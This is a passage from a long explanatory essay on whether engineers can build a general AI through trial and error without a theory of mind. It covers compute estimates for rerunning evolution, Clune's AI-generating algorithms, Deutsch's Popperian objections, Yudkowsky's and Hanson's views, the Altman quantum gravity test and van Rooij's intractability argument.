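This probability is about 21 per cent for seven hard steps (the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson), about 1 per cent for twenty, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. So Earth's history fits a few hard steps much better than hundreds. Hard steps should also be spread over billions of years, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

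This limits the number of hard steps, but even one could be almost impossible. The physicist Brandon Carter also used the timing to argue that intelligence does not evolve very easily. If it usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, it would be odd for ours to have taken most of Earth's habitable period. It would also be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet like ours, so he concluded that the usual time was probably much longer.

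Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it. In particular, the clever animals are evidence against a great obstacle between the first nervous systems and the brains of crows, the stretch of evolution that seems most relevant to building an AI. Their conclusion is fair. Even if evolution was lucky at some point, engineers may not need the same luck, because they can sometimes copy what evolution found. Artificial neural networks, for example, began as a rough copy of nerve cells.

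### How much computing would a rerun take?

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They started with about 10¹⁹ insects and assumed each had 100,000 nerve cells, as many as a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ cells, which they raised to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. They also assumed that the computer would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

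The cost also depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A very simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. Models that treat groups of cells together could cut this to about one operation per cell, while the most detailed models need around 10 billion. The required speed is therefore:

10²⁵ cells × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

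Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but their own inputs lead to a higher low end. The total is larger by a further factor of about 3 × 10⁷, the number of seconds in a year.

In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used evolution as one of several yardsticks and estimated that it took about 10⁴¹ operations. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

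| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Rerunning evolution: Shulman and Bostrom's published low end | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Rerunning evolution: Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Rerunning evolution: Shulman and Bostrom's low end, recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Rerunning evolution: Shulman and Bostrom's high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations is about 200 trillion times the size of Grok 4's training run. If the largest runs of 2026 were a hundred times bigger than Grok 4's, the figure would still be two trillion times larger than they are. If the largest run quadrupled in size every year from 2025, it would take about 24 years to reach 10⁴¹ operations.

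Engineers might need far less computing than this because they could select for intelligence directly, which evolution did not do. Much of evolution consisted of other changes, such as immune systems and parasites adapting to each other. The same fatal mutations also kept recurring, and selection often favoured animals that matured quickly or used little energy over cleverer ones. Engineers could also skip the evolution of cell chemistry, since computers run on electricity, and test a candidate without simulating its whole life.

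The estimates, however, cover only nervous systems. Creatures evolved in a physical world, whereas engineers would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation would need to be very realistic, and suggest that a simpler world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better. But if it had to reproduce the smallest physical details, the computation would be infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation but could take millions of years. And if intelligence arises on very few planets, one rerun of evolution would probably fail, so engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets.

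Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether efficient methods would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Reducing Cotra's figure to the amount used to train Grok 4 would take a factor of about 10¹⁴, well within that range. The estimates therefore rule out a straightforward rerun of evolution for now, but leave open whether a more efficient one is feasible.

Some ways to simulate evolution with less computing would require knowledge. A simulation obviously doesn't need to include digestion, but choosing a simulated world that rewards abstract reasoning requires some idea of what encourages it. Evolution produced minds without anyone understanding them, but that doesn't show that people could do the same with much less computing. They might need some understanding to use less, although they might also find some of the shortcuts by trial and error.

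### Trying to do it on purpose

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed a way to look for those shortcuts. He observed that most AI researchers invent one component of intelligence at a time and assume that someone will eventually combine them. He listed dozens of these components and thought that combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme. He proposed instead an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn to produce the components, and eventually a general AI, by itself.

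Apart from evolution, Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first tried to write programs that could see. When this worked badly, they designed detectors for features such as edges and let the machine learn how to combine them. From around 2012, networks learned the features as well, and performed better. Clune expected learning to replace manual design of the learning machines themselves, too.

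His proposal has three parts:

- **Architectures.** A search program tries out different ways of wiring up a neural network. By 2019, such programs had already found designs that beat the best human ones on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- **Learning algorithms.** A slow outer process produces systems that learn quickly, much as evolution produced brains that can learn within a lifetime. One system made this way learned 600 tasks in a row without the usual problem of each new task wiping out earlier ones.
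- **Environments.** The process invents its own training tasks and puts them in a useful order, so that a learner always has something suitable to learn next.

Clune considered the third part the hardest. Rewarding environments that make learners more intelligent requires a way to define and measure intelligence, and people have failed to agree on one for centuries. Even a perfect measure might not help. Bacteria would all score zero on an IQ test, so you couldn't use their scores to choose which to breed. Rewarding higher scores can also lead the search the wrong way. Someone who wanted a microwave oven in 1900 and rewarded engineers for heating food faster would probably have ended up with better stoves, because the microwave oven came from radar technology.

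Clune suggested rewarding an environment when learners make progress in it and when skills from earlier environments help them learn it faster, though he did not claim to know that this would work. His plan is meant to avoid the need for a theory of intelligence, but its designers would still have to find out what makes an environment good for producing intelligence.

He also denied that this was an "evolutionary approach", since the outer process could use gradient descent or other methods instead of mutation and selection. The process would start with some components supplied by its designers, which might include several types of artificial nerve cell and a rule for keeping different kinds of learner in different niches. He expected them to need fewer components than the usual approach requires, and thought his path was more likely to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure.

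Clune said that learning as much as possible is the only approach we can be certain is able to work, because it already has. Evolution on Earth does show that such a process can produce a mind. But the process might usually fail, since only places where it succeeded have anyone to observe the result. Nobody knows whether a version small enough to run on a computer would keep the features that mattered.

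Artificial evolution has had real but limited success. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported an experiment with Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs, in which programs that performed logical operations could copy themselves faster. In 23 of 50 populations, programs evolved that could perform the most complicated of the rewarded operations. This depended on partial credit for simpler operations, as in the phrase search. When the experimenters rewarded only the most complicated operation, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

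Nobody has produced an artificial world that keeps generating new kinds of complexity as life on Earth did. Clune blamed this on environments that stay the same. A program that plays Go against itself can become extremely good at Go, but it won't learn to drive or write poetry however long it plays. He and his colleagues tried to solve this with POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while the walkers learn to cross them. Walkers sometimes transferred from one course to another, and some mastered courses that walkers trained directly on them could not, although every course was still a strip of ground to walk across.

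Later work has combined evolution with language models. In 2025 Clune and others described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions that work. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside it did not change, though, and had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. This is good evidence that trial and error can improve an AI system, but not an example of intelligence evolving from simple beginnings.

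### Two objections to evolving a mind

In Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It*, Brett Hall, a science communicator who promotes Deutsch's ideas, objects that evolutionary algorithms don't really reproduce evolution by natural selection. Nobody has written a program in which artificial creatures respond to environmental pressures by becoming more and more complex. Hall takes this as a sign that people don't fully understand natural selection, following Deutsch's maxim that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it.

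Hall is right about the record so far, and Clune says much the same about artificial worlds. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a faster computer would be enough to evolve a mind. But the problem is a lack of understanding of the evolutionary process. If researchers found out how to set up open-ended evolution, they could run it without knowing how the resulting minds worked. The maxim also doesn't show that people must understand whatever they produce, since Thompson's program found a circuit that he could not have designed on paper.

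Deutsch objects on moral grounds to creating an AI through evolution, which he has called potentially "the greatest crime in history". In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, Patel asked him why it would have to involve suffering. Deutsch explained that he meant a simulation of how humans actually evolved from creatures that were not people. Patel suggested that the experimenters could stop the simulation when a general intelligence appeared.

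Deutsch replied that there would be no obvious moment to stop. He thinks our ancestors first used creativity to copy one another's customs and ideas, and for many generations had no mental resources left to use it for anything else. They would already have been people, and suffering, but an observer would have seen little sign of new thinking. By the time the simulation produced a mind its makers recognised, many others would have lived miserable lives.

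This argument depends on Deutsch's conjecture about how creativity evolved, which nobody has confirmed. Even if the conjecture is wrong, though, experimenters who can't tell when a creature becomes a person can't be sure of stopping in time. The objection is about whether rerunning human evolution would be morally acceptable, and gives no reason to think it's impossible, since the crime Deutsch describes could happen only if the simulation produced people. He also limited the charge to simulations of actual human evolution, so it wouldn't automatically apply to Shulman and Bostrom's simpler artificial worlds. The makers of those worlds would still need some way to tell whether anything in them could suffer.

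## Why do some hold that designers must understand a mind before they can build one?

Anyone who thinks that engineers need a theory of the mind has to explain why natural selection produced minds without one. Deutsch answers that engineers working by trial and error would need a test for which programs were getting closer to a mind, and he thinks nobody can write one. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued more modestly that researchers who don't understand intelligence have no good reason to expect their methods to work, even though some of those methods would. His argument could hold even if Deutsch is wrong about what engineers can build.

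### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made his case in the essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged in 2012, and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, which appeared in 2019. Taken together, his argument is roughly this:

1. What makes something a person is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Nobody can specify a new explanation in advance, so nobody can write a test that picks out the programs that create them.
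3. Without such a test, engineers can't steer a search towards this ability.
4. Training a program to meet a fixed objective also narrows what it can think, which removes the ability the engineers want.
5. So someone must first work out how minds create explanations, and this is a problem for philosophy.

Deutsch thinks people use this ability even when they learn a complicated skill by watching someone. Suppose a man cuts a groove in a piece of wood, gathers dry kindling and puts it in the groove. A child who wants to copy him can't see his purpose, so she has to guess what he is trying to do and how each action helps, then correct her guesses. Otherwise she won't know which of his movements matter.

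This view of learning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists guess at theories and then look for errors in their guesses, rather than extracting theories from observations. He called this "the method of trial and the elimination of error", and Deutsch applies it to children and artificial minds too.

Deutsch accepts Popper's view that a mind must learn by trial and error, but denies that its makers can produce one by rewarding behaviour. In Popper's account, a mind makes its own guesses and criticises them using its other ideas, which it can also revise. For about two thousand years, for example, astronomers had accepted only theories built from circles. Johannes Kepler eventually dropped that requirement while studying the orbit of Mars, and found that the orbit was an ellipse. Engineers who train a program vary the program but keep their own standard of success.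 A program rewarded for finding better combinations of circles would have found those, not an ellipse. Deutsch compares trying to build a mind this way to trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours.

He also denies that statistics can supply the missing guesses. Bayes's rule tells you how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H when you see some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

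Suppose the child has thought of only two purposes, making a bowl and making a weapon, and gives each a probability of ½. That leaves zero for making a fire. The rule updates each probability by multiplying it, so this one stays at zero whatever she sees next. The rule can shift probability between the bowl and the weapon, but it can't add the fire to her list.

Readers on the forum LessWrong replied, in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, that mathematicians already have a solution to this problem. Solomonoff induction starts with every possible computer program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more probability, and drops the ones that conflict with the data. It never has to invent a hypothesis, because the list already contains everything a computer could calculate. But the list is too long to search. A string of 100 bits can store only about a dozen letters of text, and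 there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such strings. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

One reader insisted that creativity is just search. Another answered that this was correct but unhelpful, like calling dark matter "just physics". The hard part is finding good guesses quickly, and Deutsch doesn't know how to do that either. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that Popper's method doesn't solve this problem, because anyone who follows it still has to decide which of countless hypotheses to consider. Deutsch could reply that how to decide is the idea he thinks is missing, but then Popper's philosophy gives an engineer much less to work with than he suggests.

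### Can anyone write the test?

In the unabridged 2012 essay, Deutsch imagined asking programmers for a program that could explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects the movement of galaxies. If they gave the program a list of acceptable explanations, they would have to think of the explanations themselves, and the program would create nothing new. He concluded that they would need an algorithm with the right abilities, and writing that algorithm was the original problem.

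This conclusion doesn't follow, because a test doesn't have to contain the answer. Thompson's program measured voltages and contained no diagram of a working circuit. A LessWrong reader similarly pointed out that a computer could check each proposed theory of dark matter against astronomers' existing measurements.

An explanation has to do more than fit the measurements, though, since a table of them would fit perfectly and explain nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if you changed its details, it would no longer account for what it explains. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another goddess with another grievance, and the story would account for winter just as well. The modern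 explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Nobody can change its details so freely, and it correctly predicts that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

Turning "hard to vary" into a formula would be difficult. But people can often recognise a good explanation without one, as the sheepdog breeder could recognise a promising pup. So it seems possible to understand the goal at least well enough to tell better explanations from worse ones.

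Deutsch partly agrees, since he shares Turing's expectation that we will know an artificial mind when we see one. His better argument is that being able to recognise a mind doesn't help anyone build one. He imagines a huge online project in which a program improves by talking to human judges. This would lead to a mind only if a program that kept the judges unsure for longer whether it was human was closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that, since the program might just be learning better tricks.

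This is the same problem of partial credit that made the typing monkey fail when the scorer approved only the complete phrase. Deutsch's conclusion would follow if no test could detect any stage on the way to a mind. But he has given a reason to distrust only one score, how long a program can fool people, and other scores might do better.

He also objected that a computer couldn't run the Turing test automatically, because the judge would have to be able to think. A LessWrong reader gave a good counterexample. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose you try to evolve a program that predicts this fairly well. If it predicts that some program will run forever, and that program stops after a thousand steps, you know the prediction was wrong. So a simple scorer can catch errors in a task it can't do itself. It might miss many others,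 but a search can make progress with an imperfect scorer.

### Evolution had no test for thinking

Natural selection produced people without testing any creature for its ability to explain things, and one LessWrong reader cited this as a case where the supposedly impossible method worked. The reader whose claim this challenged replied that he had been talking about modern people using modern programming languages. That clarification is reasonable, but it changes his claim from one about what trial and error can do to one about what engineers can do with it in practice.

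Deutsch's account of human origins raises a further problem for his position. He argues that the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, because technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so in a typical generation nobody lived to benefit from any progress. In his account, people were helped to survive by preserving the knowledge they already had, which they did by copying complicated behaviour from their elders. Such copying requires guessing what the behaviour is for, so the best copiers were also good at creating explanations.

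If this is right, evolution rewarded accurate copying, and explanatory creativity came with it. An engineer could also reward copying, without knowing how to recognise a good explanation. Deutsch doesn't draw this conclusion, and he wrote in 2019 that no AI of the time could imitate new and complex behaviour as our ancestors did. But his theory gives engineers a reason to try rewarding copying. Pretraining is arguably a rough version of this approach, since a language model learns by predicting what people wrote.

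Deutsch partly defends his view by saying that nobody knows how to stop an artificial population from getting stuck in conformity, as he thinks the first people did. That problem might slow an evolutionary experiment, but wouldn't stop one from producing a mind.

So a search can reach explanatory creativity without a test for it. In practice, though, engineers don't have billions of years, so they need a score that leads to a mind fairly quickly, and Deutsch's argument is still a good reason to doubt that they could identify such a score in advance.

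### Does a fixed objective make a mind impossible?

Engineers can usually check a program by comparing its output with what they wanted. But Deutsch says an artificial mind has "no specifiable functionality", because it could decide it wanted something else. According to the talk summary in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he regards AI, as a computer program, as the opposite of AGI. He thinks engineers have improved ordinary AI, such as chess programs, by narrowing the possibilities it considers, whereas a person must be free to consider any idea.

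He illustrates how badly testing suits this aim by imagining a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience and an exam at the end of term. The example shows that you can't train someone to disobey simply by rewarding them for following an instruction to disobey.

But Deutsch confuses what a process rewards with what the resulting mind wants. Natural selection has always favoured leaving descendants, yet people use contraception and join monasteries. A process with a fixed standard of success can therefore produce a mind that doesn't adopt that standard as its goal. Schools also give everyone the same exams, and some students still become rebels, although Deutsch believes that testing harms creativity in people as well.

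Training can narrow or broaden the range of a program's ideas, depending on what it rewards. A program that predicts many kinds of text has to deal with law, cooking and physics, so improving its score can require broadening that range.

Deutsch's argument is stronger when the best new ideas look like mistakes. Astronomers who insisted on circular orbits would have marked Kepler down for the ellipse. A training process with the same standard would push a program away from such an idea just as it was about to make a discovery. This limits what engineers can achieve with a badly chosen score, but they can sometimes choose a better one. Astronomers could have scored theories by how accurately they predicted the position of Mars, and the ellipse would have done very well.

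### Why would the answer have to come from philosophy?

Deutsch thinks creating an artificial mind is entirely a problem of philosophy, rather than computer science or the study of the brain. He says that without Popper's theory of knowledge, engineers can't begin to guess what their program has to do. In the unabridged essay, quoted in exde601e's *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he compared building a mind without understanding it to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough".

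The comparison works against a plan to do nothing but make a program bigger, but it works less well against trial and error, because nobody tests skyscrapers for lift and then bases the next design on the one that produced the most.

Deutsch is nevertheless optimistic that little remains to be discovered. He argues that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

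The differences are small by the standards of software. Geneticists have counted about 35 million places where a single letter of DNA differs. Recording which of the four possible letters appears at each place takes two bits, for a total of about 70 million bits, or nine megabytes. Insertions and deletions add more, but most of the differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence.

A LessWrong reader pointed out a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence requires four components, and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth might be small, but an engineer who discovered it would still have to build the other three. In *Creative blocks*, another LessWrong discussion of the essay, another reader added that some of the information might come from the mother's body during pregnancy, or from culture. Neither reader mentioned that if the step from ape to human was small, an engineer's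 search might find it, as blind evolution did. The DNA argument therefore gives little support to the view that only philosophy can find the answer.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in 2012 in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible, but he blamed its absence on weak computers, a shortage of research money and the difficulty of combining components, rather than on a missing philosophical idea, as Deutsch had. He thought general intelligence comes from many different processes working together, as they do in the brain, and that getting them to help one another is slow and tricky engineering work.

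Events since then mostly favour Goertzel. Researchers got vastly more computing power and money, and their systems became far more capable without the kind of breakthrough Deutsch called for. Goertzel seems to have been less right about combining components, because much of the improvement came from training single large networks. He also had his own theory of how the components should fit together, so he wasn't recommending blind trial and error.

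Deutsch does not have to count any of this as evidence against him, because he maintained in the talk with Siskin that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he thought this about every possible achievement, no evidence could count against his view, but in 2025 he agreed to a test.

### The quantum gravity test

Physicists describe gravity with Einstein's general relativity, in which matter and energy curve space and time. They describe the other known forces with quantum theory. A theory of quantum gravity would bring the two together, and physicists have been looking for one for about a century.

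Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model called GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025.

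The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about mechanically acting on them. A physicist, for example, notices a problem with existing theories, decides that it matters and looks for an explanation. A machine that only answered people's questions would lack the part of thinking that he considers most important.

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. The objection would be a serious problem for a definition of AGI based on doing most human jobs, but it is less serious for Deutsch, who thinks the ability to create explanations works on any subject.

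It is harder to decide whether to believe the story. A language model has been trained on many scientists' accounts of their discoveries and could easily make up a plausible one. Testers would have to compare its story with detailed records of its work to see whether it had considered other problems and why it had dropped them. People's memories of their own discoveries aren't entirely reliable either, but we have other reasons to believe that people choose what to work on.

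Altman's test is consistent with Deutsch's earlier argument, because he denied only that recognising a finished mind would help people build one. But in 2019 he had written that engineers would have to give up the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. By accepting the test, he risked being proved wrong about what that technique could produce, because a model made this way might pass.

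He apparently still had doubts about large language models (LLMs) in 2026. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists a discussion he led on 30 July called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

In late November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. He works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, and he wrote the paper with the company's model GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that their collaboration ran to about 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

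The proposal covers gravity in empty space, without matter. Chandrasekaran claims that it leads back to Einstein's equations, with their usual quantum corrections, at low energies. He also claims that it gives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is roughly the number of hidden ways in which the black hole could be arranged. In the units physicists prefer, the main part of this formula is:

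entropy = area of the horizon ÷ 4

Many physicists expect a correct theory to produce this result, so getting it would be encouraging. But approaches that disagree with one another can also produce it. VentureBeat reports that the theory is unverified and that physicists are contesting it. A computer-checked proof would not settle the matter, because even flawless mathematics might not describe the world.

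The paper wouldn't pass Altman's test even if the theory were right. By VentureBeat's account, people still set the agenda in research of this kind and supply the initial strategies. Another physicist, Nathaniel Craig, had used the same model in November on a long-standing problem about describing particle physics on a grid of points. He supplied the strategy, and the model led the detailed proof work. Similarly, Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month, but a mathematician had posed the problem in 1859.

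The models may still be able to create explanations. A doctoral student whose supervisor chose the problem can still come up with the idea that solves it, and that takes thought. If Chandrasekaran's theory holds up, and its central idea came from the model, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view that training can't produce explanatory creativity. It wouldn't settle whether a model can choose its own problems.

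### Yudkowsky's complaint

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls talking to a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it can't make a network work better. His argument doesn't depend on Popper or on any definition of a person.

He is plainly right that ignorance doesn't help, but a requirement to understand everything can hinder designers. Thompson would never have found his circuit if he had accepted only circuits he understood.

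Yudkowsky went on to list five plans that he had heard for building an AI:

- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become so complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Type in a very large number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a brain and copy it cell by cell.
- Use a huge amount of computing power to rerun evolution.

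Yudkowsky thought these plans appealed to people because they let them believe in success without solving the problem. One man he knew kept insisting that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars. Yudkowsky compared this to imagining that you could hit the problem with a really big rock.

He complained that such hopes had no justification. AI researchers couldn't explain, step by step, how their programs would become intelligent, just as a medieval alchemist couldn't explain why a recipe should produce gold. He noticed that neural network researchers had criticised the older, logic-based approach to AI for years without asking how all its deductions were supposed to add up to intelligence. He thought they couldn't ask because they had no answer to the same question about their own programs.

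Yudkowsky conceded that rerunning evolution would eventually work, and he conceded the same about copying a brain. Someone copying a brain would need to know how each type of cell responds to its neighbours, but wouldn't need a theory of what makes the whole arrangement intelligent. The one-line summary that MinibearRex quoted leaves out this concession and makes true understanding sound necessary for any real progress.

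He made no such concession about the supercomputer running neural networks. Of the five plans, this is the closest to what AI companies later did. They raised enormous sums, bought as much computing power as they could and trained very large networks. The plan turned out much better than its place on the list suggested, though the companies didn't need to match the brain's speed first.

This doesn't refute what Yudkowsky said about justification. A gambler who wins still had no good reason to expect to win. But people can have good reasons to expect success without having a theory. If each larger network has done better than the one before, an engineer has some grounds for building a still larger one.

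In 2008, Yudkowsky was asking for much less than a theory of intelligence. When a reader objected that serious researchers had already moved on to statistical learning, he agreed that this was an improvement and praised the field because its researchers could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. Wolpert and Macready thought a designer must know something close to this to justify a method in advance.

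Finally, Yudkowsky appealed to the history of science. Stars, chemistry and life all once seemed mysterious. Alchemists memorised many things you could do with acid and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone, but most of them probably never thought that they needed to discover atoms. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier and they could better judge what was possible. They could see, for example, that no mixture of acids would turn lead into gold.

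He developed the point in the Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate (2011). He said we know why building a star would be hard, since it would take a vast amount of hydrogen. Building a mind feels very hard because we don't know how to do it, but it might turn out to be merely confusing.

These examples are good evidence that insight makes work easier, but weaker evidence that it has to come first, since engineers greatly improved the steam engine before anyone formulated thermodynamics. And nobody could know in 2008 whether a fairly small set of principles would explain a huge number of facts about intelligence, as it does in chemistry.

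### What if there is no simple theory?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Robin Hanson, the economist who compared evolution to picking locks, warned against overrating insight. He argued that some systems may be "a mass of details", which can be mastered only by mastering the details. He thought anyone relying on future insights should ask how many they would need and how often such insights come, and he didn't find the record encouraging.

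Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was confusing the question of whether compact insights into intelligence exist with the question of whether people could find them in a reasonable time.

In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation usually consists of a few good ideas followed by a lot of detailed work. He gave the example of Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It had an elegant design and improved for a while, then slowed down. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, so he started Cyc, a project to give a computer an enormous store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had been collecting knowledge for years and still didn't seem to work as well as Eurisko, which he took as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson thought Cyc might simply need more knowledge.

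Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had quite described what would work. In *Shared AI Wins*, posted the day before Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI would have to inherit much of the knowledge people had already accumulated. Language models did inherit it, as he expected, but they got it by learning to predict ordinary writing, without anyone sorting the facts and entering them into a system like Cyc.

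Hanson's comment also suggests an answer to people who want a theory first. If intelligence is mostly a mass of details, there may be no compact theory to find, and waiting for one would be a mistake. The mind would still need those details, but its designers wouldn't have to master them, because gradient descent can store them in a network's weights without anyone knowing what they are.

### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

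When asked in 2008 whether he was using neural networks, Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not". He and Soares later accepted that such networks had succeeded where theory had not. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), they describe attempts to understand intelligence as years of dead ends, and say that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs instead.

This is a large change in Yudkowsky's view of which methods get results, but not in his view of what is strictly necessary. He still compares AI to alchemy. He and Soares think a "chemistry" of AI could exist, but that researchers are nowhere near it.

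They give three reasons for thinking that people could eventually understand intelligence. Physics and chemistry turned out to account for life, though scientists once doubted they ever could. The same kind of brain that made stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, without evolving a special part to do so, so there is probably some general method behind both. And some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, apparently because they have forgotten telling it, which suggests that their brains carry out a stable calculation that someone could in principle trace.

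Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that part of the theory already exists. Mathematicians can say precisely what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another, and how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Programmers fully understood the principles behind Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because they wrote its code by hand.

The example of the axes and reactors is the most persuasive of these, but it doesn't prove their conclusion. A general ability might still depend on a huge number of separate tricks that happen to be useful for many tasks, as Hanson suspected. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something like this could be true of ChatGPT. It might produce the same behaviour for thousands of different reasons in different parts of the network, and scientists might still struggle to understand it after decades of study.

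Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this rules out a general theory of intelligence, and they compare the situation to fire. No two logs burn in exactly the same way, and perhaps nobody will ever predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but people still learned what fire is and how to control it. They had lit fires for hundreds of thousands of years before they understood combustion, so a theory of intelligence could also arrive long after the first artificial minds. Yudkowsky and Soares want one sooner, mainly because they think people would need it to build a superhuman AI safely.

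## Has anyone proved that learning from data cannot reach a human-like mind?

Neither Deutsch nor Yudkowsky offered a mathematical proof that people can't make a mind by trial and error. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, have since claimed to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could in principle think like a person. But they argue that nobody could build such a machine in practice, because it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Their theorem seems sound, but it concerns a much more general problem than learning to behave like a person.

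### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it, *b*. She draws her examples from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

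Situations and behaviours are both strings of 0s and 1s. A situation takes *n* bits to describe, so *n* measures how complicated it is. For each situation, a set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia also has limited memory, so her program can be at most K bits long. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within that limit for an algorithm A that satisfies:

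probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat that chance. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random picking succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so if A succeeded 2 per cent of the time, its margin would be one percentage point.

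The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/n². Van Rooij and colleagues call a margin like this "non-negligible". Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as her probability of finding such an algorithm is also non-negligible. They chose these weak requirements because, they reason, if she can't feasibly meet them, building a convincing artificial person must be harder still.

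### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Suppose that, for an input of size n, one method takes n³ steps and another takes 2ⁿ. When n is 10, the first takes 1,000 steps and the second takes 1,024. When n is 100, the first takes a million steps and the second takes more than 10³⁰.

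The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method in this sense. The class NP contains those where a proposed solution is easy to check, whether or not it is easy to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives familiar examples, such as working out whether a player at a given position in Super Mario Brothers can get to a given level.

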